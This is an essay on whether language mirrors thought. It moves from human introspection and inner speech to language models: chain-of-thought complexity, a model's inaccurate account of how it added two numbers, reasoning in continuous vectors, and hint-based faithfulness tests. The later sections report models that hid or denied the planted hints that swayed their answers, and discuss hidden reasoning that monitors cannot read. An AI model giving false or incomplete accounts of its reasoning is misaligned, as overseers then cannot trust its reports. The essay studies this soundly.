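A participant called Dorothy was walking tiredly down a hall, dragging her feet on the carpet. She was thinking something like "Pick up your feet—it sounds like an old lady", but she experienced no words. Even so, she was particular about the wording, and found "I should pick up my feet" and "I sound like an old lady" less accurate.

Hurlburt takes such reports largely at face value. He and his colleague Sarah Akhter say that the thought is typically present all at once, with no rhythm or unfolding, which is close to Vygotsky's description of the boy in the blue shirt. They also compare it to a complete sentence, because the person is thinking something definite about a subject. If Hurlburt is right, a thought can have the kind of content a sentence has while its parts have no order in time, and people can observe this.

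Carruthers suggested in 2009 that these reports are interpretations. People may be using words or images without realising it. On his theory, Dorothy could have concluded from the noise of her feet, her tiredness and perhaps some inner speech that she was thinking she should pick up her feet. She wouldn't have noticed drawing this conclusion, so the thought would have seemed simply to be there. It would be easy to put into a sentence because words had helped her identify it.

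Hurlburt and his colleagues reply that people are more likely to mistake wordless thought for inner speech than the reverse, since they tend to assume that thinking is inner speech. Participants often first describe these experiences as inner speech and are then surprised to find no words in them. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique add that the same people report inner speech on other occasions, and ask why they would overlook their words only some of the time.

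The participants' surprise is good evidence that they are not just repeating their existing beliefs about thinking, as Nisbett and Wilson might have expected them to. It is weaker evidence against Carruthers's theory, which requires only that a person infer what she was thinking and fail to notice any words. Inner speech may be easier to notice at some times than at others. The method also falls between Ericsson and Simon's good and bad cases. The participant makes a note almost immediately after the beep, but the interviewer later asks about fine distinctions that the participant may not have attended to at the time.

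Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept that thoughts like Dorothy's occur, but think they seem propositional because they are the beginnings of speech. On a common account, inner speech goes through much the same stages as ordinary speech does in Levelt's model, from message to words to sounds. At each stage, the brain predicts the result so that it can check for errors. If a speaker stops just before moving her mouth, the predicted sounds become conscious, and she hears an inner voice. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique propose that if she stops before the sounds are ready, only the predicted meaning becomes conscious, so she has a thought that is already organised for a sentence but has no words she can hear.

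This would explain why people can express these thoughts so easily, and why having them feels like doing something. It also allows a thought to be ordered without unfolding in time. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique think its concepts are arranged as the speaker's language requires, but that she would experience them one after another only if she pronounced them. They connect these thoughts with another experience Hurlburt's participants describe, in which a person inwardly says a sentence with a gap where a word should be, or even feels the rhythm and tone of speaking with no words at all.

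They also argue that the thoughts are in the speaker's own language, not in Mentalese. Dorothy could tell "it sounds like an old lady" from "I sound like an old lady", and English marks this difference with the subject and the verb. But "it" and "I" refer to different things, so any mental language that could represent both her and the noise she made could mark the difference too. Their better argument is that people hesitate only among a few very similar wordings, which suggests little translation is needed. This argument may not cover every case either. They admit that unbidden thoughts are a problem for their account, because nobody seems to have intended to say them, and that some participants describe wordless thoughts as almost seen rather than almost spoken.

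If they are right, Dorothy's sentence matches her thought closely because the thought was already becoming that sentence. We could then learn little from the match about thinking that is not preparation for speech. Their account also suggests that wordless thoughts should differ between speakers of different languages. An English speaker might think that someone drove back, while a Spanish speaker's thought might be organised around coming back, with the driving added, as in *volvió conduciendo*. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique know of no evidence yet that this happens.

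## The view that the words are part of the thinking

The last of the five views is that words are often steps in the thinking rather than accounts of it. For example, the woman might mutter "340" and "68" while she multiplies 17 by 24. On this view, those words are part of the calculation and don't mirror anything. They become a report only if she later offers them as one, for instance when someone asks how she got 408.

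The philosopher Andy Clark makes the same case for notes on paper. In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), he retells an exchange between the physicist Richard Feynman and the historian Charles Weiner, who had called Feynman's notes a record of his day-to-day work. Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper. Clark takes this literally. In long multiplication, the brain does a series of small sums while the paper keeps the digits in their columns. If someone rubbed out a carried digit halfway through, the answer would probably change. Critics reply that paper can affect thinking without being part of it. This dispute matters little for the question of mirroring, since both sides agree that the marks help to produce the answer.

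### Reasoning in inner speech

Inner speech might do the same job without paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives the philosopher Keith Frankish's example of someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. She silently asks herself, "What will it be like?" The question prompts memories of earlier parties, which lead to a prediction, "Henry will probably be there." That prompts her to consider how tiring Henry is, and she decides not to go. Each sentence sets a small problem that automatic processes can solve, and Frankish counts the sentences as parts of the thinking.

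Wade Munroe's example is closer to the muttered 340. According to a leading theory of working memory, people retain a number by repeating the sound of its name, and they store only the sound. Someone who will need a six later in a calculation recites "six", then has to interpret the sound as the number again when she uses it. Munroe concludes that the inner speech was essential to her reasoning, not just an aid. His argument depends on this theory of memory being correct.

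In *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, Langland-Hassan doubts that inner speech can carry a proposition. He first argues that it always represents the sounds of words. People use it to judge silently whether two words rhyme, and sound affects their memory even when the task has nothing to do with sound. In a 1966 experiment, people correctly recalled sequences of similar-sounding words, like "man cat cap map can", only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for sequences like "pit day cow pen sup".

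Suppose the woman silently says "Ann taught Ben". If this is a single state with two contents, it represents both how the sentence sounds and that Ann taught Ben. Langland-Hassan argues that no single state could have the right effects for both. Thinking about the sound might lead her to notice that "Ann" rhymes with "pan", whereas thinking about Ann might lead her to show Ann the letter. He also considers whether a meaning could attach to a sound as a colour attaches to a dog that someone sees. The comparison fails because the dog really has the colour, but the word "dog" is not a dog.

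This leaves him with two options. Either inner speech represents only sounds, or what seems to be one episode is two states that occur together, one about the sounds and another whose content is the proposition. Under either option, the experience of hearing English in one's head doesn't show that the proposition itself is in English. José Luis Bermúdez rejects the starting point. He thinks inner speech has a sound-like quality but represents only what the words mean.

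If Langland-Hassan is right, silent English sentences are probably not thoughts, but they could still be steps in thinking. He gives the example of a shopper who has lost her list and pictures the written word "bananas". The image represents letters, but it brings bananas to mind. Munroe's "six" works in the same way, as does a digit on paper, which contributes to a calculation only when somebody reads it. On this version of the view, the words carry results from one stretch of thinking to the next, and the thinking between them may have a very different form.

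### Reasoning after the loss of language

Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can hardly understand or produce a sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person believes. They couldn't do this if people reasoned only in words. Brain scans of healthy people are further evidence against that view, since the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to sums and logic puzzles. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) review both kinds of evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*.

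In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who had trouble with sentences like "Ann taught Ben", where swapping the names gives another sensible sentence. But they could subtract in either direction, which requires tracking which number to take from which, and could work out sums with brackets. They apparently didn't need the grammar they had lost to bind numbers to their roles.

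A person who cannot speak might still have inner speech, but Langland-Hassan notes that patients who can no longer judge rhymes silently also describe their inner speech as gone. So the evidence counts heavily against the claim that all reasoning takes place in a natural language. It does not count against Mentalese, which aphasia might leave intact. Words could also still be steps in reasoning, because people who can manage without a tool may still use it when they have it. The men in Varley's study had learned arithmetic long before they lost language, and they worked with written numerals, which are external symbols of the kind Clark has in mind.

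### Five cups and a ball

A person can think for longer before speaking, but a standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it has to write to gain many more steps of computation. Theorists have made this point precise using problems like the shell game.

Five identical cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under C. Someone swaps the cups in two places, then in another two, and so on. The model receives the list of swaps and must output the ball's final position. If it can write, it can record the arrangement after each swap.

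| Places swapped | Arrangement | Place of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | B D E C A | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | B D E A C | 5 |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries would cover every case. The work per line stays the same however long the list gets.

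Without writing, the model has to go from the list to the answer in one pass. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

A shortcut might avoid this. With two cups there is one, because whether the ball has moved depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. For five cups, nobody has found a shortcut that works for any number of swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that more familiar tasks contain the same problem, such as following a chess game from a list of moves or a story in which five people keep trading coins.

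The belief that no shortcut exists rests on the conjecture that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if each gate may take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of that length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers think that NC¹ contains more, but nobody has proved it. In the 1980s, David Barrington showed that the five-item problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, so if the two classes differ, TC⁰ circuits can't solve it for lists of every length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers (the type of network behind most language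 models) inside TC⁰ when they write no intermediate steps.

The result concerns lists of every length, so it doesn't set a number of swaps at which a particular model must fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound for one pass of Gemma 3 27B was over 11,000 elementary operations in a row, which could be enough for a long list.

### How much power written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a model can gain from different amounts of writing.

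| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

They proved that writing helps by showing how each token can record one step of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer. A Turing machine can also imitate a model that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* tokens in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, which limits how much writing can help. They assume that the numbers inside the model become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The proof that writing helps also requires idealised attention and a small change to the standard architecture.

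*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes fixed precision, with rounding after every operation, as in real hardware. This makes a single pass even weaker, and for long enough inputs it cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. But with *T* written tokens, a model can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, because it writes the output of one gate at a time and uses it in later passes. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, though.

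They also explain why very short texts add little. A model that writes only about log *n* tokens, each a 0 or a 1, can produce only about *n* different texts. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one.

The same researchers trained small models to combine rearrangements of five items. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each rearrangement did well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back. These models also did poorly, which suggests that the benefit came from using the written results.

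Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that the gains do not stop at some level. Let CoT(*r*) be the problems a model can solve with about *r* written tokens, where *r* may grow with the input but is at least its length. Then for any ε > 0, however small,

CoT(*r*) is strictly contained in CoT(*r*^(1+ε)).

For example, a model can solve some problems with about *n*^1.01 tokens but not with about *n*. The proof starts by assuming that the extra tokens add nothing. Padding the inputs with blank symbols extends this assumption to larger and larger numbers of tokens, until it contradicts the theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Le and colleagues therefore don't need the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹, though they keep most of Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions about the model. Their proof shows that such problems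 exist but doesn't identify a familiar one.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested models on animated videos with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. All the existing models they tried scored close to one in three, the rate for guessing. When they trained Molmo2 to write out where the objects moved before answering, its accuracy rose above 90 per cent. The theorem does not readily explain this result, because it covers five or more objects and most of the models were already doing badly after a single swap. Some of Google's Gemini models wrote orderly accounts of swaps that had never happened and then drew the conclusion that followed from them. They had trouble seeing the swaps, and writing more steps could not fix that.

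### What the text has to contain

The theorems show that a model sometimes needs to write intermediate results, but not that the text describes how the model got them. For example, the model constructed in Li and colleagues' proof could be given a circuit with two inputs, both 1. A NOT gate reverses the first input, which gives 0. An AND gate then checks whether that 0 and the second input are both 1, and also gives 0. The model writes "0 0". Later gates may depend on these tokens, but a reader could not tell from them which kind of gate produced each one. In the construction, that information is in the numbers that encode each token's position.

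The lines in the cup example are easier to read, but they describe the arrangement of the cups, not how the model worked it out. "C B E D A" is correct whether the model updated the line above or combined the swaps in pairs. With only five swaps, the model might even have found the ball's final place before writing any lines. For a long enough list, the text has to carry information forward, but nobody else needs to be able to read it. A model could assign an arbitrary word to each of the 120 arrangements, write "heron, kettle, plum", and track the ball just as well. Such text still differs from filler text, which carries no intermediate results.

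Extra steps do not always require words. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple single-layer recurrent network, which passes a vector from each position to the next, could learn to combine the rearrangements. Language models that reason in vectors can likewise add steps without writing them out.

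## Parallel computation and the sequential account a model gives of it

A language model writes one token at a time, but within each forward pass it does many calculations in parallel. When someone asks how it reached an answer, its reply has to mention those calculations in some order, and that order may not exist in the calculations themselves. The difference can be large, as in a sum that Anthropic's researchers studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024.

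### How one model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two main paths that run in parallel when a model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95. The estimate can be rough because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 to anything between 90 and 100.

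When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools.

| The model's account | The closest match in the paths the researchers traced |
|---|---|
| Added 6 and 9 to get 15 | Looked up that the sum ends in 5 |
| Carried the 1 | None |
| Then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | Estimated the whole sum as about 92, at the same time |

In the school method, the ones must be added before the tens, because their sum determines whether to carry a 1. The model estimates the whole sum directly, so the estimate doesn't depend on adding the ones first and needs no carry. The account is therefore wrong about the order as well as the parts, although it correctly includes the 6 and the 9. There is still some order within each path. For example, the model has to register the last digits before it can look up how their sum ends.

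### How the researchers found the paths

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 9". To see what the addition features did, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. Features that depended on the size of the sum made diagonal bands, and features that depended on last digits made regular grids. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer.

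This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by intervening on the model's features. When they reversed the last-digit feature of either number, the last-digit path shut down but the estimate of 92 stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate size had the opposite effect. If the model had been carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens, disrupting the ones should have disturbed the rest of the sum too.

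When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the feature for the 9, it answered 91 rather than a number ending in 2, the last digit of 6 + 6. They therefore warned against reading too much into the exact digits.

The same feature for 6 and 9 also works outside explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

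They also say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The second network is an imperfect copy, so it could have missed another path. This possibility matters more for the claim that the model carried nothing than for the claim that it used two paths, because the interventions directly support the two-path claim.

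### Why the account was wrong

The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for an explanation, in case the model used a different method there than for the bare sum. They found the same features, so the model's account of that calculation was false.

This is unsurprising given how the model learned to add and to explain addition. Training adjusted its connections until correct answers became more likely, which did not require them to follow a method that people use. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. A child usually learns the procedure for carrying and the words for it together, whereas the model's two skills could develop separately.

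A defender of the model could say that "How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification, and that a person who knew the answer at once might also reply by showing the working. On that reading, the model gave a correct derivation of 95. The derivation would still mislead anyone who took it as a report of how the model computed the answer.

### Other evidence on how networks add

Other studies have also found networks that add by combining several partial results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains a method that a small network learned for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network treats each number as an angle. With ten numbers on the circle, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their total is 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees, the position of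 5. The network adds the angles by using the formula

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

and a similar one for sines. It does this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found related structure in general-purpose language models. Their activations for a number included its size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models kept much of their accuracy when the researchers removed everything else from those activations. This is consistent with separate calculations that are combined at the end. But this structure doesn't account for everything in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also has features for sums that begin with particular digits, and those features have no natural place on a circle.

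The evidence is clearest in small, purpose-built models. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that the inputs to the units of one layer in a small trained transformer almost exactly matched the wave pattern that the circle method predicts. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested whether models use such patterns to compute their answers. Its small models could still solve modular sums when the researchers kept only the average of a layer's activity and five wave components, and they needed those components to perform well.

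However, networks do not all add in the same way. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether models that learn addition from scratch develop these wave patterns depends on how the input divides numbers into tokens. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation develops depends unpredictably on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the connections. Two models could therefore reach the same answers by different methods. If both had learned to explain sums from the same textbooks, they would give the same explanation, which could accurately describe at most one of them.

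### Feeding a vector back instead of a word

The addition takes place within a single forward pass. On longer problems, a model that reasons in words has to choose one token after every pass. Its last layer may give several next steps high probability, but only the chosen token becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this restriction with a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's final activation straight back as the next input without choosing a word. They call these vectors continuous thoughts. They train the model on written solutions, replacing the written steps with vectors in stages. They claim that one vector can hold several possible next steps, so that the model explores them together instead of settling on one too early.

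*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen when a model has to find what can be reached in a network of one-way links. Suppose six towns, A to F, are connected by five one-way roads: A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and F to D. The model has to determine whether a driver starting at A can reach E or F.

Each town has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After *c* steps, the model's continuous thought is

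(1/√*k*) × the sum of the vectors for every town within *c* roads of A,

where *k* is the number of those towns. To see whether a town is in the thought, the model multiplies the thought by the town's vector and adds up the results.

| Steps | Continuous thought | Match with E | Match with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (A + B + C)/√3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (A + B + C + D + E)/√5 | 0.45 | 0 |

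The model needs only two layers to do this. The first layer gathers the two ends of each road into one place. In the second, attention picks out every road that starts from a town in the current thought and adds the town at the other end. At the second step, it adds D and E at the same time because B and C are both in the thought. It doesn't use the road from F because F is not in the thought. A final operation removes traces of other towns and gives the remaining towns equal weight.

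A model that wrote one town at a time might go from A to B to D, reach a dead end, and have to return to A before trying C. With vectors, if every shortest route has at most *k* roads, *k* vectors are enough, however many towns there are. For a standard transformer that reasons in words, the best result known to Zhu and colleagues requires on the order of *n*² tokens for *n* towns. With 1,000 towns and shortest routes of at most 10 roads, that means 10 vectors compared with roughly a million tokens.

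This comparison of two known methods does not prove that words can do no better, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They leave a lower limit for words to future work. The figure of *n*² is easy to understand from another construction, in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which visits up to *n* towns and, for each of them, writes a token about every town in the network.

One written search is much shorter when there are few roads. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studied idealised models in which each attention head looks at a single position. For some networks, such a model has to write at least on the order of

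(number of roads) × log(number of towns)

tokens, and a written search can achieve this. With 1,000 towns and 2,000 roads, that is roughly 20,000 tokens, far below a million but still far above 10. Since the idealised models differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, the result does not settle how the two methods compare in general. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also concludes that reasoning in vectors allows more efficient parallel computation.

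However, if every town needs its own direction, the vectors need more dimensions as the number of possible towns grows. They would need fewer if the directions only had to be nearly at right angles.

The final vector also omits the route, since it includes E but does not record that the search reached E through C. If the model then said "I went from A to C and then to E", the route would be correct, but a listener could still misunderstand the search, which had looked at B and C in parallel and reached D and E at the same time.

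### Whether trained models hold several alternatives

A construction shows what a network could do, but training might produce something else. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems that required three or four steps. It was almost always right with continuous thoughts, but only about 75 per cent of the time with written steps. A twelve-layer model with written steps reached 83 per cent, and guessing would give 50. As the theory predicts, the continuous thoughts were more similar to the representations of towns within reach than to those of other towns. At the first step, attention to roads that the search could use averaged 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other roads.

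By the fourth step, though, those figures were 0.29 and 0.12, and roads on the correct route received 2.23. The trained model seems to have favoured promising branches instead of weighting them all equally. The researchers suspected this was because its training examples showed only correct routes. But when they trained another model to name any town at the right distance, it distributed its weight similarly.

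*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives indirect support from a model that runs the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. The model needed at least as many rounds as there were links in the route, and with one round fewer its accuracy dropped to chance. It was trained on routes of up to five links and worked perfectly on routes of up to eight, but failed at ten. These results fit a search that advances one link per round, but they do not show how many branches the model was following.

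The results differ for models that have already learned ordinary language. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, first studied Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and gives the model a weighted average of the vectors for several possible next tokens. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, replacing this mixture with the single likeliest token left the activations almost unchanged, with an average similarity of 0.996 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. One reason is that the mixtures usually consisted almost entirely of one token. When they did contain alternatives, these were often punctuation marks or prepositions, which do not amount to different lines of reasoning.

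The researchers also gave another model artificial mixtures of equally weighted tokens. Its last layers still narrowed these to very few candidates, and this tendency grew during training. They argue that training a model to predict the next word causes this narrowing.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then adapted four existing language models to use Coconut. The smallest, GPT-2, got 99.0 per cent of the search problems right both with and without its continuous thoughts. Removing them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in any of the four models. The final answer already dominated the vectors at the first step, so the models had apparently found it while reading the question. Small models trained from scratch behaved as Zhu and colleagues had found. Their vectors favoured the correct next item but kept some weight on the alternatives, and removing the vectors reduced the accuracy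 of a two-layer model from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

That drop is good evidence that the model depended on its vectors, but it probably overstates how much information they carried. A model that had only lost the information could still choose between the two candidates and be right half the time. This one scored 13.8 per cent, so the removal seems to have also disrupted how it answered. The effect of width further supports the theory, because the construction needs width to keep the towns apart. Among models of about the same total size, one with two wide layers scored 96 per cent, while one with twelve narrow layers scored 72 per cent and hardly used its vectors.

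In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut, but gave it fixed extra inputs where Coconut would feed back its own activation vector. The control showed the same search pattern, with probability moving towards the right answer over successive steps, so the pattern doesn't show that feeding vectors back produced it. As in the study by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, Coconut could do without its vectors on these problems, since removing them lowered its accuracy only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent.

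The vectors mattered much more on school mathematics problems, where Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent without them. Researchers had read intermediate results from such vectors, particularly those of CODI, a related method that trains a model to compress written steps into vectors, and had taken this as evidence of hidden working. But Aswal and colleagues could read such results from their control models too. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less well as the solution went on. The vectors may help to produce the answer, but they do not seem to reproduce the written solution step by step.

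Aswal and colleagues also warn against sorting vectors into used and unused. On the search problems, some answers stayed the same when Coconut's vectors were removed entirely, but could change when the most influential directions in those vectors were greatly amplified. A model may have several ways to reach an answer and switch to another when one is removed. The evidence that one vector can hold several alternatives therefore comes mainly from small models trained from scratch on artificial problems. Coconut models adapted from ordinary language models can show similar patterns without relying on them.

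### The views about order

A vector that holds D and E together is a working example of the view that a thought is present all at once. It has no order for a sentence to copy, and some trained networks need such vectors to get the right answer. Diderot and Wundt thought that speech spreads out what the speaker already has in mind, but the model's account of 36 + 59 does not do that. Because speech is sequential, even an accurate account would have had to mention one path before the other, for example "I estimated about 92, and I knew that it ended in 5". Speaking in sequence did not require the model to mention a carried 1.

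Rhyming verse provides better evidence that a plan can exist before the words that express it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the next line, and suppressing "rabbit" changed the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, and the model had candidate last words ready, not a whole line. Wundt's view would therefore hold for the rhyme, but much of the rest could still fit Paul's.

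The addition example supports the interpretive view most, because the model gave the explanation that anyone who had been to school might give. The language-of-thought and measurement views made no claim about order, so the example doesn't count against them. If words are part of the thinking, their order can be informative in a way that a later explanation is not. When a model's later steps depend on what it has already written, the text shows the order in which the written results became available to those steps. But a model can also produce some intermediate results in sequence within a single pass, without writing them, so the text may still leave steps out.

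The six-town example offers a way to test whether a model searches several branches at once. After the first step, a researcher could subtract C from the continuous thought, leaving A and B. If the model works as Zhu and colleagues describe, the next vector should contain D but not E, because the model would only be adding C back from A in that step and could not yet follow the road from C. After two steps, it should then be no more likely to choose E than F. Subtracting B instead should remove D but not change the answer. A model that had found the answer while reading the question would choose E in both cases.

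## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may help produce the answer. That makes it more likely to be an accurate account than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which it wrote after answering. But even reasoning that helps produce an answer may not describe how the model reached it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition taken from earlier work. Faithfulness comes in degrees, because a text may name some causes of an answer and omit others.

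A text can be faithful even if the model didn't need to write it. For example, a model might solve an easy sum without writing and still describe correctly how it did so. By contrast, a model that tracked the five cups in arbitrary words would need its text, but no reader could follow it. Researchers call text monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing, such as whether it is cheating. One revealing sentence may be enough, even if the rest of the text leaves out most of the process.

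### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test. They pushed models towards particular answers by adding features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct option, and found that the models' reasoning did not mention these features. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses a four-step version of the test.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
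2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass step 4. Because the same system answers with and without the hint, the test avoids the problem that Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had with comparing groups. But a model whose answers are unstable might switch after any change of wording, and sometimes land on the hinted option by chance.

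Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 models, some from early 2026, and found rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. MiniMax-M2.5 was at 73.1 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3. Model size explained little of the difference between models, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal.

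| What the hint claims | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give it as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These figures depend on the grading method. Young's main grader, another language model, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure also passed any text that contained telltale words, and it gave a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor hint, compared with 53.9 under the main grader. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but often did not present his opinion as their reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models under one procedure and first under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored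 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The percentages are therefore more reliable for comparing hints within a study than for measuring how honest a model is.

Tests that plant only wrong answers may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A hint that conflicts with the model's own working gives it something to discuss, but it can pass over one that agrees. Outright denials are harder to excuse than omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing any hints in the question, although the hints had influenced their answers.

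The test is also becoming less useful for some models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few switched answers to examine.

### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one. A model does many things at once, and a short text cannot include them all. Reasoning that omits the hint may be right about everything it mentions.

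They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of switched cases. They then sampled many texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, it came close to 0.9 with 16 samples. This is weaker support than it looks. If each text mentions the hint with probability *p*, the chance is

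1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

which is already 0.89 when *p* is 0.13 and *k* is 16. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but it says little about the 87 per cent of texts that don't. When the hint took the form of tags or black squares, extra samples made hardly any difference.

Their causal evidence is better. They separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for option B, and those arguments might lead it to choose B. The text would then correctly give a late cause of the answer but omit an earlier one, like the shopper's remark that the knit seemed finer.

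*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the hint test still refutes a simple picture in which the question leads to the written reasoning and that reasoning alone leads to the answer.

### Cutting and altering the text

Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning, the missing sentences made no difference to that answer.

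In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's working and let it continue. In one question, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its working, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67. The last two columns below give roughly the average chance that a cut or a mistake changed the answer.

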